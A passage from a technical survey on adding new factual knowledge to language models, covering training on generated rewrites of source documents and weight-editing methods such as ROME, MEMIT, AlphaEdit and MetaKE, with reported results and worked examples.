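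When both models used retrieval, the trained model still scored 2.2 points higher than the original, so having the facts in its weights helped a little even when the relevant passage was in the prompt.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase the same texts using three fixed prompts, which asked for easy, medium and difficult versions. Accuracy rose much more slowly as the amount of text increased, and they stopped at 38 million tokens. Paraphrases preserve which things the author discussed together. If one chapter links a character to a ship and another links the ship to a planet, a paraphrase of either chapter is unlikely to link the character to the planet.

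GPT-4 Turbo is a far stronger model than Llama 3 8B, so some of the gain might have come from GPT-4 Turbo's own knowledge. This is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because the trained model beat GPT-4 Turbo's score from memory. Yang (2026) tested the possibility directly in *Continually Self-Improving AI* by using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the generator. Accuracy was lower for any given amount of text but rose at the same rate, and with 334 million tokens it passed GPT-4 Turbo's 51.3 percent. Yang also tried the method on 15 lecture transcripts from technical courses, and accuracy on exam questions rose from 48.3 to 53.9 percent.

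### Why each gain costs more text than the last

Accuracy in the main experiment rose log-linearly with the amount of generated text. Each doubling added about the same number of points, whether from 20 to 40 million tokens or from 200 to 400 million. Yang and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model of coverage.

The model treats a source as a network of entities in which some pairs have a stated link. A language model knows exactly the links it has trained on and infers nothing further. At each step of generation, the algorithm picks two entities at random and looks for a chain of stated links that leads from one to the other. If it finds a chain, it writes out the connection between the starting entity and every entity along the way, and training adds these links to what the language model knows. After $t$ steps, the share of all possible links that it knows is approximately

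$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1-\sum_k \mu_k\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share stated in the source, and $C$ is the share that a chain of stated links can reach. The reachable links fall into groups, with group $k$ making up a fraction $\mu_k$ of them. Each link in group $k$ has probability $a_k$ of turning up in any one step, so the probability that it is still missing after $t$ steps is $(1-a_k)^t$.

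Some links appear much more often than others, because an entity on many chains comes up repeatedly, while one at the far end of a single chain comes up only when the algorithm happens to pick it. For example, if three equal groups of links have probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 of appearing at each step, half of the links in each group have appeared after about 7, 69 and 693 steps respectively. Each further third of the material therefore takes roughly ten times as much text. Combining many such groups gives a curve that rises quickly at first, then almost logarithmically, and finally levels off because rewriting cannot supply facts that do not follow from the source.

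The formula fits the measured accuracy closely, but it has several adjustable parameters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds for the middle phase would hold equally for other curves that rise ever more slowly, so the choice of a logarithm rests on the data. The assumption that one exposure is enough to learn a link is also hard to reconcile with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models need to see a fact in several forms.

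### Active Reading

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model decide how to rewrite each document. The model first reads the document and proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline, explaining a concept by analogy, or writing questions for itself. In a separate prompt, it then applies each strategy to the document, and the outputs become training text. In the task-specific version, the model is also told what kind of test to expect, writes questions that might appear on it, and proposes strategies that would help answer them.

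Lin and colleagues compared this with simpler methods on two tests, SimpleQA and FinanceBench. SimpleQA has short questions about obscure facts, written to be hard for language models. The researchers kept the 3,449 questions that had a Wikipedia page as a source and trained on those pages. FinanceBench asks about companies' financial filings. Each rewriting method produced about 4 billion words. All the trained models started from Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

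| Training text | SimpleQA, Wikipedia subset | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| None, but correct document in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 |

On the SimpleQA questions, the trained model matched the untrained model given the right page. On FinanceBench it remained far behind, and Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to questions that require reasoning over the documents. Because Wikipedia was already in the pretraining data, the model had probably been trained on the SimpleQA facts before Active Reading made them retrievable. The 66 percent on SimpleQA therefore does not show how well the method teaches new facts.

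To find the cause of Active Reading's advantage, Lin and colleagues checked whether the answers to 100 questions appeared anywhere in the generated text. After about 75 generated pieces per source, every method's text contained most of the answers, and the question-and-answer text contained the most. But adding more text still helped, and models learned more from Active Reading than from the question-and-answer text. The Active Reading texts did overlap less with one another in wording. These results fit poorly with an account based only on coverage, such as EntiGraph's, although SimpleQA asks for single stated facts, while many QuALITY questions depend on connecting several parts of a story.

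The 66 percent also came from training on a small, well-chosen set of pages. When Lin and colleagues made the set 4 or 16 times larger with other Wikipedia articles, accuracy on the same questions fell substantially. The wrong answers were often near misses. Asked who received an engineering award in 2010, one model named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year according to the same document. Raising the learning rate 30-fold and adding much more ordinary pretraining text to the mixture reversed the decline, with the number of training steps on the relevant pages unchanged. Such replay normally protects old knowledge, and Lin and colleagues have no settled explanation for why it also helped with the new material.

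They then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, which produced 1 trillion tokens. They mixed these with 1 trillion tokens of pretraining text and trained WikiExpert-8B on the mixture for four passes. The model scored 23.5 percent on the full SimpleQA test, compared with 7.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and 17.1 for the 405-billion-parameter version. On Natural Questions, which reflects what people commonly search for, the score rose only from 29.0 to 31.2, while the 405-billion-parameter model scored 41.5. The gains were mostly on obscure facts, and accuracy rose much less than in the experiment with selected pages.

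### A test on 117 news articles

The Wikipedia and QuALITY texts are old enough that a model may have seen them, or discussions of them. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) used 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, whose pretraining data ended in September 2022. They trained the model on the articles plus 1 to 40 rewritten versions of each, then asked it 468 questions.

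Training on the articles alone helped modestly. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of rewritten versions, and the best method nearly matched a system that retrieved the most relevant article for each question. That method used four prompts, which asked for a simple version, a version in the style of Wikipedia, a terse and difficult version, and a set of questions with answers. Abonizio and colleagues conclude that varied prompts teach more than a single paraphrasing prompt, but most of the advantage in this experiment seems to have come from the question-and-answer prompt. Used alone, it did better than the other three prompts together, which did about as well as plain paraphrasing.

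They also tracked seven tests of general ability. Small amounts of training text raised the average score, perhaps because the tests suit a model that was just trained on next-token prediction. The average declined with more versions, although plain paraphrasing showed no clear trend. These runs used no replay, unlike those of Yang and of Lin and their colleagues.

### Combining questions with documents

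Han and colleagues compared paraphrasing, EntiGraph, Active Reading, and questions with answers on QuALITY under the same conditions, with up to 700 million generated tokens. All four methods leveled off below the score of the original model with retrieval. Among texts written by an 8-billion-parameter model, questions with answers were the most effective per token, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found. Han and colleagues suspect the results differ because their answers included a short explanation. When they trained on answers without the explanations, accuracy was poor.

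With an equal mixture of Active Reading documents and explained answers, accuracy did not level off and reached 67.0 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for retrieval. Giving the generator a specific question to focus on while writing each document raised accuracy further, to 68.2 percent. Mixing several kinds of documents without questions had brought almost no benefit.

Han and colleagues propose that documents mainly teach the facts and that questions mainly teach the model how to recall them. To test this, they combined documents about the QuALITY stories with questions about medical records. The medical questions could not teach anything about the stories, yet the model learned more from this combination than from the story documents alone. Questions about the stories helped even more, so they teach facts as well.

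Across three tests and two models, the full recipe beat retrieval in five of six cases. Adding retrieval to the trained models raised accuracy to an average of 5.9 points above retrieval with the untrained models. This is a larger benefit than EntiGraph showed, and the gain was greatest on medical records. Larger models also seem to need less generated text to match retrieval. Han and colleagues estimate that a 14-billion-parameter model would need 102 times as much generated text as source text, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model 813 times as much. They extrapolated both figures from a fitted line, beyond the amounts of text on which they trained those models.

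Simple methods can compete with elaborate ones. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote seven fixed prompts for such things as key concepts, implications, a case study, or a discussion between two readers, and generated equal amounts of text with each. At large scale, this matched or beat EntiGraph and Active Reading. One of the prompts generates questions with answers, so part of the method's success may come from also mixing questions with documents.

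Another approach varies the training input without generating new text. *KItCAT* (2026) describes training on deliberately corrupted input, for example with some tokens masked. Simple corruption gave the best results on three of four datasets, and it also improved training on text generated by paraphrasing and EntiGraph.

### Models that learn from their own reading

Many of these experiments used a generator stronger than the model being trained. A developer updating the strongest available model has no stronger generator and must rely on the model itself. Abonizio and colleagues found that Llama 2 learned as much from its own paraphrases as from those of GPT-4o, a far stronger model.

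SEAL, introduced by Zweiger and colleagues in 2025, trains a model to write better training text for itself. In the loop that Tang and colleagues describe, the model writes text based on a passage, and a copy of the model trains on that text. The copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy is the reward. Reinforcement learning updates the original model to make highly rewarded text more likely, and the loop repeats. With only a few generated texts per passage, a model learned more from SEAL's output than from text by the much stronger GPT-4.1.

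Each reward requires a separate round of fine-tuning and testing, so the method takes a lot of compute. It also requires test questions, which developers with new documents often lack. Tang and colleagues found that SEAL's texts became repetitive when they generated many, so its advantage shrank as the number of texts grew. The number of texts can matter as much as how well the model that writes them is trained. The original setup used five texts per passage and reached 58.2 percent accuracy on a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Raising the number to 27 brought accuracy to 70.7 percent.

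Context distillation uses the document more directly. A model with a document in its prompt usually answers questions about it well, and the aim is to make the same model answer that way without the document. One copy, the teacher, keeps its original weights $\theta_0$ and sees the document $d$. The other copy, the student, has trainable weights $\theta$ and sees only the question $q$. Training lowers

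$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid d,q)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid d,q,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,P_{\theta}(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\Big)$$

The teacher generates an answer $y$. At each position $t$, the KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's, given the answer so far, and it is zero when they agree. Suppose the document reports Sheinbaum's inauguration. After "The president of Mexico is", the teacher might give "Claudia" a probability of 0.97 and the student 0.05, and training moves the student toward 0.97. Training also moves the student toward the way the teacher divides the remaining 0.03 among other tokens, which ordinary training on a written answer would ignore.

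This is a form of self-distillation, since teacher and student start as the same model. In a common variant, the student writes the answer and the teacher, which has the document in its context, scores every token. Training then corrects mistakes the student actually makes. Because the targets follow the model's own way of writing, training on them should disturb unrelated behavior less than training on text from another source. The method still needs varied questions, and the student can learn only what the teacher extracts from the document.

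Yang and colleagues note that this approach would be useful to a company whose every query begins with the same long documents, because the company would pay for training once and then send much shorter prompts. Results so far are mixed. Han and colleagues list two 2025 systems based on this idea, Cartridges and deep context distillation, among many attempts that had only limited success.

### The cost of generating text

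Han and colleagues estimate the computation for generating and training as

$$C \approx 2MD + 6ND$$

where $M$ and $N$ are the numbers of parameters in the generator and in the trained model, and $D$ is the number of generated tokens. For 700 million tokens, a 70-billion-parameter generator and an 8-billion-parameter model, this comes to about $1.3\times10^{20}$ operations, three-quarters of them for generation. They convert this to 18.5 hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor, assuming that it runs at its maximum speed throughout. Real runs cost much more. Yang and colleagues needed about 41 hours on eight H100s for the training alone.

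The formula also leaves out the cost of reading the source. The generator has to process the whole source text before it writes each piece, so shorter pieces cost more per token. Yang and colleagues paid more than $5,000 at 2024 prices for 28 million tokens of short questions and answers. The model learned a great deal from each of those tokens, but EntiGraph's longer texts were a better use of the money.

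A weaker generator is cheaper, but the evidence on how much it reduces quality is inconsistent. Han and colleagues found that moving from an 8- to a 70-billion-parameter generator improved documents by 4.5 percent on average and made almost no difference for questions. Lin and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model learned more from its own Active Reading texts (66.3 percent) than from those of a 70-billion-parameter model (62.3 percent). They suggest that text close to what a model already understands may be easier for it to learn from.

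### Errors in the generated text

A model trained on a generator's mistakes can learn them as facts, just as it can learn a false claim from documents written to assert it. Yang had the researchers label 150 random sentences from the EntiGraph texts. Slightly more than half were subjective, such as interpretations of a character's motives. The source supported 94.4 percent of the roughly 70 others (95 percent confidence interval, 88.9 to 98.6).

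An isolated error probably does little harm when many other generated texts state the fact correctly. But if the generator makes the same error every time, for example because it misreads an ambiguous sentence or relies on its own outdated knowledge, the error would appear in the training data in hundreds of different wordings, and models learn best from such varied repetition. The QuALITY texts are fairly easy to read, and Yang expects more errors with material such as research papers. None of these studies measured whether the trained models had learned particular errors from the generated text.

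Training text that omits the source of a fact causes a related problem. Han and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the text did not name, for example, the company and document behind a financial figure. A sentence like "Revenue rose 4 percent" is true of one filing but false of many others.

### When training text resembles the test

A generator that writes hundreds of questions about a short article will eventually produce some that are close to the test questions, so high accuracy may reflect training on near-copies. This risk was higher for Abonizio and colleagues because GPT-4o wrote both their test questions and part of their training text. They confirmed that no question appeared in both sets. Still, leaving out the question-and-answer prompt lowered accuracy a lot when GPT-4o was the generator and less when Llama 2 was, as expected if GPT-4o tends to generate the same questions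 again. They recommend the version without generated questions as the safer guide to performance in real use.

Training on answers in the test's format can also raise scores. Han and colleagues' test prompt asks for a short explanation followed by an answer, and their training answers have a similar format. Their experiment with medical questions shows that such practice raises scores even when it teaches none of the tested facts. This is a real improvement for a developer who wants a model that answers questions, but it makes the score a poor measure of how many facts the model has learned.

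EntiGraph's summaries from memory are better evidence on this point, because its training text contained neither test questions nor requests for summaries. Yang and colleagues also asked their trained model to compare one author's articles on dentistry and on the film *Fight Club*. The model produced a comparison, even though EntiGraph never combines entities from different articles and the generated text therefore contained no such comparison. The researchers present this as an illustration and did not measure how often such answers are correct.

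## Changing selected weights to edit a fact

Training on rewritten text can take hundreds of generated versions of a source. A developer who knows exactly which fact is wrong can instead calculate a change to one or a few weight matrices that makes the model answer "Claudia Sheinbaum", and add it to the weights. Researchers call the best-known methods of this kind "locate-then-edit" because they first look for the matrices that matter most for recalling facts.

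### A feed-forward matrix as a memory

In each feed-forward layer of a transformer, the first matrix and a nonlinear function turn a token's vector into a longer vector $k$. The second matrix, $W$, then produces $v = Wk$, which the model adds back to the token's vector. Locate-then-edit methods treat $W$ as a memory in which $k$ is a key that identifies a subject, such as Mexico, and $v$ is a value that contains information about it.

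Suppose that all keys have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. Then the matrix

$$W=\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

returns exactly $v_j$ for the key $k_j$, because $k_i^\top k_j$ is 0 for every other key and 1 for $k_j$ itself. Keys in Llama 3 8B have 14,336 entries, so at most 14,336 of them can stand at right angles. The model knows about many more subjects than that. Its keys therefore overlap, and a change meant for one of them leaks into others.

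### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, retrieves a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save every vector it computes.
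2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer.

The difference in the probability of "Seattle" between the second and third runs measures how much that one vector affects the prediction. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

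From this, Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts while the model processes the last token of a subject's name, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. They tested the idea by writing new facts into one of those layers.

### ROME

The resulting method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, changes a single feed-forward matrix. For the Mexican presidency, the procedure is as follows.

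1. Choose the key $k_*$. The software places "Mexico" after 50 short random texts, reads the key at the last token of the name each time, and takes the average. Words after the name cannot affect this key, and averaging removes most of the influence of the words before it. So $k_*$ stands for Mexico in general, and questions about its capital or currency produce similar keys.
2. Choose the value $v_*$. Gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Claudia Sheinbaum" when it replaces the layer's normal output at that token. The weights stay fixed during this search.
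3. Change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$.

The search in the second step minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log P_z[o^*\mid x_j+p]\;+\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P_z[\cdot\mid p']\,\big\|\,P[\cdot\mid p']\big)$$

over the candidate vector $z$. $P_z$ gives the model's probabilities with $z$ in place, $o^*$ is the new answer, $p$ is the prompt, and the $x_j$ are random texts in front of it. The second term keeps the model's continuations of $p'$, here "Mexico is a", close to what they were, so that Mexico remains a country.

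For the third step, ROME looks for the matrix that fits all the old keys and values as closely as possible in squared error while returning exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$. The solution is

$$W' = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The developer estimates $C$ by summing $kk^\top$ over many keys computed from a sample of Wikipedia text. The matrix records the directions in which keys usually point. $\Lambda$ is a column and $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$ a row, so their product has rank one, which gives the method its name.

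A case with two dimensions shows what the formula does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, $k_*=(1,1)$ and $v_*=(2,0)$. Before the edit, $Wk_*=(1,1)$, so the output has to move by $(1,-1)$. Dividing by $k_*^\top k_*=2$ gives $\Lambda=(0.5,-0.5)$, and

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

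The new matrix sends $(1,1)$ to $(2,0)$, as intended. It changes the output for any other key $k$ by $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$. This change is zero for $(1,-1)$, which is orthogonal to the edited key. The key $(1,0)$ is not orthogonal to the edited key, so its output changes to $(1.5,-0.5)$.

$C$ makes the change smaller in commonly used directions. Suppose keys close to $(1,0)$ are common and keys close to $(0,1)$ are rare, so $C$ has diagonal entries 9 and 1. The edit then moves the output for $(1,0)$ only as far as $(1.1,-0.1)$, and most of the change is to the output for $(0,1)$.

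Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements they compiled, such as "Pierre Curie worked in medicine." On CounterFact, reliability is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. This test is lenient because the new answer doesn't have to be the model's most probable answer. Generalization is measured the same way on rephrased prompts. Locality is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer is still more probable than the new one. The table gives percentages for GPT-2 XL after single edits.

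| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning either damaged the model's facts about similar subjects or failed on many rephrasings of the prompt, while ROME largely avoided both problems. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent, a difference that the automatic fluency score did not show.

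ROME writes a fact in one direction only. An edit to Mexico's key does not target the key for Claudia Sheinbaum, which the model uses to answer "Which country does Claudia Sheinbaum lead?" The edited model often misses other consequences of the new fact too. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a way to study how models store facts and did not intend it for large-scale updating.

### MEMIT

A developer who wants to update thousands of facts cannot demand an exact fit for each. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, gives up the exact fit and minimizes the combined error on old and new facts:

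$$\lVert \hat W K_0-V_0\rVert^2+\lVert \hat W K_1-V_1\rVert^2$$

The columns of $K_0$ and $V_0$ are the old keys and values, and those of $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the new ones. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, ROME and MEMIT pursue the same goal, with the new fact as a strict condition in ROME and as one more error to minimize in MEMIT. The change to the matrix is

$$\Delta=(V_1-WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(C_0+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

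$C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over sampled text, multiplied by a weight that is typically 15,000. Increasing this weight preserves old facts better but makes the new edits less complete. In the two-dimensional example with $C_0$ equal to the identity, MEMIT makes only two-thirds of the requested change, so $(1,1)$ maps to about $(1.67, 0.33)$.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, on the assumption that small changes to many matrices do less damage than a large change to one. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector that the subject's last token should have at layer 8 to produce the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to close one-sixth of the gap between the current vector and this target, runs the model again to measure the remaining gap, and edits layer 4 to close one-fifth of that. It continues this way up to layer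 8, where the edit is meant to close all of the remaining gap.

Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to write 10,000 facts from zsRE, a set of questions with true answers, into GPT-J. The new answer became the most probable one for 96.7 percent of the original questions and 89.7 percent of the rephrased ones. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, the model answered 21 percent of the edited questions correctly and under 1 percent of the unrelated ones. The unrelated questions are a weak test of damage because they come from all over the set, while edits mostly leak to similar subjects. MEMIT does better when it writes all its facts at once. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when MEMIT writes facts one after another, it increasingly damages neighboring facts and loses some earlier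 edits.

### AlphaEdit

MEMIT balances errors on old facts against errors on new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this tradeoff in *AlphaEdit* by allowing only weight changes $\Delta$ that leave the outputs for stored keys $K_0$ unchanged, so that $\Delta K_0=0$.

They estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue near zero is a direction that the sampled keys hardly use. If the columns of $\hat U$ are these eigenvectors, then $P=\hat U\hat U^\top$ is a projection matrix, and multiplying any change by $P$ removes the part that would affect the sampled keys. AlphaEdit then minimizes

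$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\rVert^2+\lVert \Delta P\rVert^2+\lVert \Delta PK_p\rVert^2$$

The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects $K_p$, the keys from earlier edits. The solution closely resembles MEMIT's:

$$\Delta P=(V_1-WK_1)\,K_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P+K_1K_1^\top P+I)^{-1}$$

In practice almost no eigenvalue is exactly zero, so AlphaEdit keeps every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01. It therefore protects even the sampled keys only approximately.

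Protecting $(1,0)$ in the two-dimensional example leaves only the direction $(0,1)$ for the edit. If the edit must still fit exactly, the result is

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This maps $(1,0)$ to itself and $(1,1)$ to $(2,0)$. But $(0,1)$ maps to $(1,0)$, so its output moves twice as far as under ROME with $C$ equal to the identity. Including AlphaEdit's penalty on the size of the change would halve the change. The table shows where each method maps four keys.

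| Change | $(1,1)$, edited | $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| ROME, $C$ = identity | (2, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, −1) |
| ROME, keys near $(1,0)$ common | (2, 0) | (1.1, −0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, −0.2) |
| MEMIT, $C_0$ = identity | (1.67, 0.33) | (1.33, −0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) | (1, −1) |
| Projection protecting $(1,0)$, exact fit | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
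| AlphaEdit protecting $(1,0)$ | (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |

Since $(1,1)$ is the sum of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and the matrix is linear, the changes in the outputs for those two keys must add up to the change in the output for $(1,1)$. An editing method can only affect how that change is divided between them. The projection does no harm if no prompt ever produces the key $(0,1)$, but if that key belongs to a real subject missing from the Wikipedia sample, the projection harms that subject more than ROME would. Locality therefore depends on how much other keys overlap with the edited one, how large the requested change is, and how well the sample represents the keys that later prompts produce. Real models have thousands of dimensions, many of them little used, so they have far more room than this example to change one key's output without affecting others.

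The measured results fit this account. When Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, locality fell from 89.5 percent to 67.9 percent with AlphaEdit and 51.6 percent with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's locality fell despite a proof that stored knowledge stays intact, because the proof covers only the sampled keys. CounterFact tests locality on subjects similar to the edited ones, and their keys are the most likely to overlap with the edit. On GPT-J, where MEMIT already reached 98.6 percent reliability, AlphaEdit improved locality from 63.6 to 75.5 percent.

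Using the released code, Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same reliability, generalization and locality as the original paper, but the edited models generated incoherent text. For Llama 3 8B, the similarity of this text to reference texts about the new fact scored 3.4, compared with 32.4 in the original paper. The incoherence was partly due to a fault in the text-generation code, which also spoiled the output of unedited models. Replacing that code appeared to repair the unedited models' text but not the edited models'. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether another software fault or the edits themselves caused the remaining damage. If the edits caused it, the probability-based scores did not reveal that the models could no longer write properly.

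Among newer models, AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8 percent reliability on CounterFact, and poorly on Gemma-2-2B, with 45.3 percent. Gemma-2 rescales the feed-forward output before adding it to the token's vector, which may distort the change that the formula calculates. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that result is less informative because even the unedited model gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about equal probability, so the test was probably not measuring what Phi-3 knew. On the models where AlphaEdit worked at first, its scores dropped sharply by 5,000 edits.

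### MetaKE

AlphaEdit stops halfway in the example because the constraints apply only after the method has chosen $v_*$. Liu, Gao and Wu (2026), in *MetaKE*, work out the general rule. For a single edit, and treating the layer as linear, the share of the requested change that reaches the weights is

$$\beta=\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

where $\rho$ depends on the key and the constraints. For MEMIT before any other edits, $\rho=k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*$, which is 2 in the example and gives the two-thirds found above. For AlphaEdit, $\rho$ is the squared length of $Pk_*$, which is 1 and gives one-half. Across 500 zsRE edits, the 95th percentile of $\rho$ was 49 times the 5th. Some facts thus get nearly the whole change and others much less, though the method chose $v_*$ in the same way for all of them.

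MetaKE changes how $v_*$ is chosen. It starts from the usual $v_*$ and calculates the change AlphaEdit would make for it. It then applies that change to a simulated copy of the model, checks whether the copy gives the new answer and responds to unrelated prompts as before, and adjusts $v_*$ accordingly. After 15 rounds, it runs the ordinary AlphaEdit update with the adjusted value. To save computation, the simulation covers only the last of the edited layers.

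In the example, giving AlphaEdit the target $(3,-1)$ would produce exactly $(2,0)$. The resulting matrix would be the same as the one from the exact projection, and so would its side effects on $(0,1)$. Because writing more of the fact brings these side effects, MetaKE also penalizes changes on unrelated prompts and large departures from the original $v_*$.

Liu and colleagues tested MetaKE on three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters after 2,000 edits, using the usual CounterFact and zsRE scores. The table shows the CounterFact results for Llama 3 8B, along with other teams' results for the older methods. BLUE is a modification that divides the weight change differently among the layers.

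| Method | Measured by | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Fang and colleagues | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | Fang and colleagues | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| AlphaEdit | Suresh and Hariharan | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 |
| AlphaEdit | Liu and colleagues | 99.2 | 86.2 | 77.2 |
| AlphaEdit with BLUE | Liu and colleagues | 99.9 | 97.6 | 77.1 |
| MetaKE | Liu and colleagues | 100.0 | 98.0 | 78.8 |

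MetaKE leads in every column but beats AlphaEdit with BLUE by less than 2 points. The teams' figures for AlphaEdit differ by 8 points in generalization and 9 in locality, so much of MetaKE's apparent 12-point lead over plain AlphaEdit in generalization may come from differences in how the teams ran AlphaEdit. On zsRE, more than half of the improvement in reliability remained when Liu and colleagues removed the information about protected directions from the feedback. Repeatedly refining $v_*$ therefore seems to help even without that information, which was the original reason for refining it. The only scores for generated text measure repetition and shared vocabulary with reference texts, so they don't show whether the edited models write correct sentences about the new facts.

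### Does tracing find the right layer to edit?

All these methods use causal tracing to help choose which layers to edit. The original evidence for this approach was that, averaged over many facts, ROME edits to GPT-2 XL generalized best in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, near the layers that tracing had identified.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the match also holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited it with ROME at nine different layers. They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for instance in layers 16 to 20. Yet edits at layer 6 achieved 99 percent of the possible increase on average. The correlation between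 tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at that layer and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

The last figure is less decisive than it seems, because ROME averaged above 96 percent at every tested layer except the final one, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. The paper's further experiments are better evidence. They repeated the analysis with MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and with other tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most consistently when the task was to make the model give the right answer from a noisy subject, which is nearly what tracing itself does.

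Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds its output to the same vector, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Their explanation resembles the earlier conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact. On this view, tracing shows where the model holds information as it processes a prompt, but not where a developer can best intervene. Hase and colleagues do not reject tracing altogether, since it also pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better than at other tokens. Their experiments cover short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

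Later work adds to these doubts. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines the reverse inference, that a successful edit shows where a model stores something. Its example concerns truthfulness rather than single facts. Interventions at the supposed location looked like strong evidence, but comparing the best possible intervention at each location removed that evidence. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing can point to different layers for different wordings of one fact, such as layers 16, 12 and 20 for three prompts about the Eiffel Tower. These are only a few examples, but they are a problem for any method that edits a single layer.

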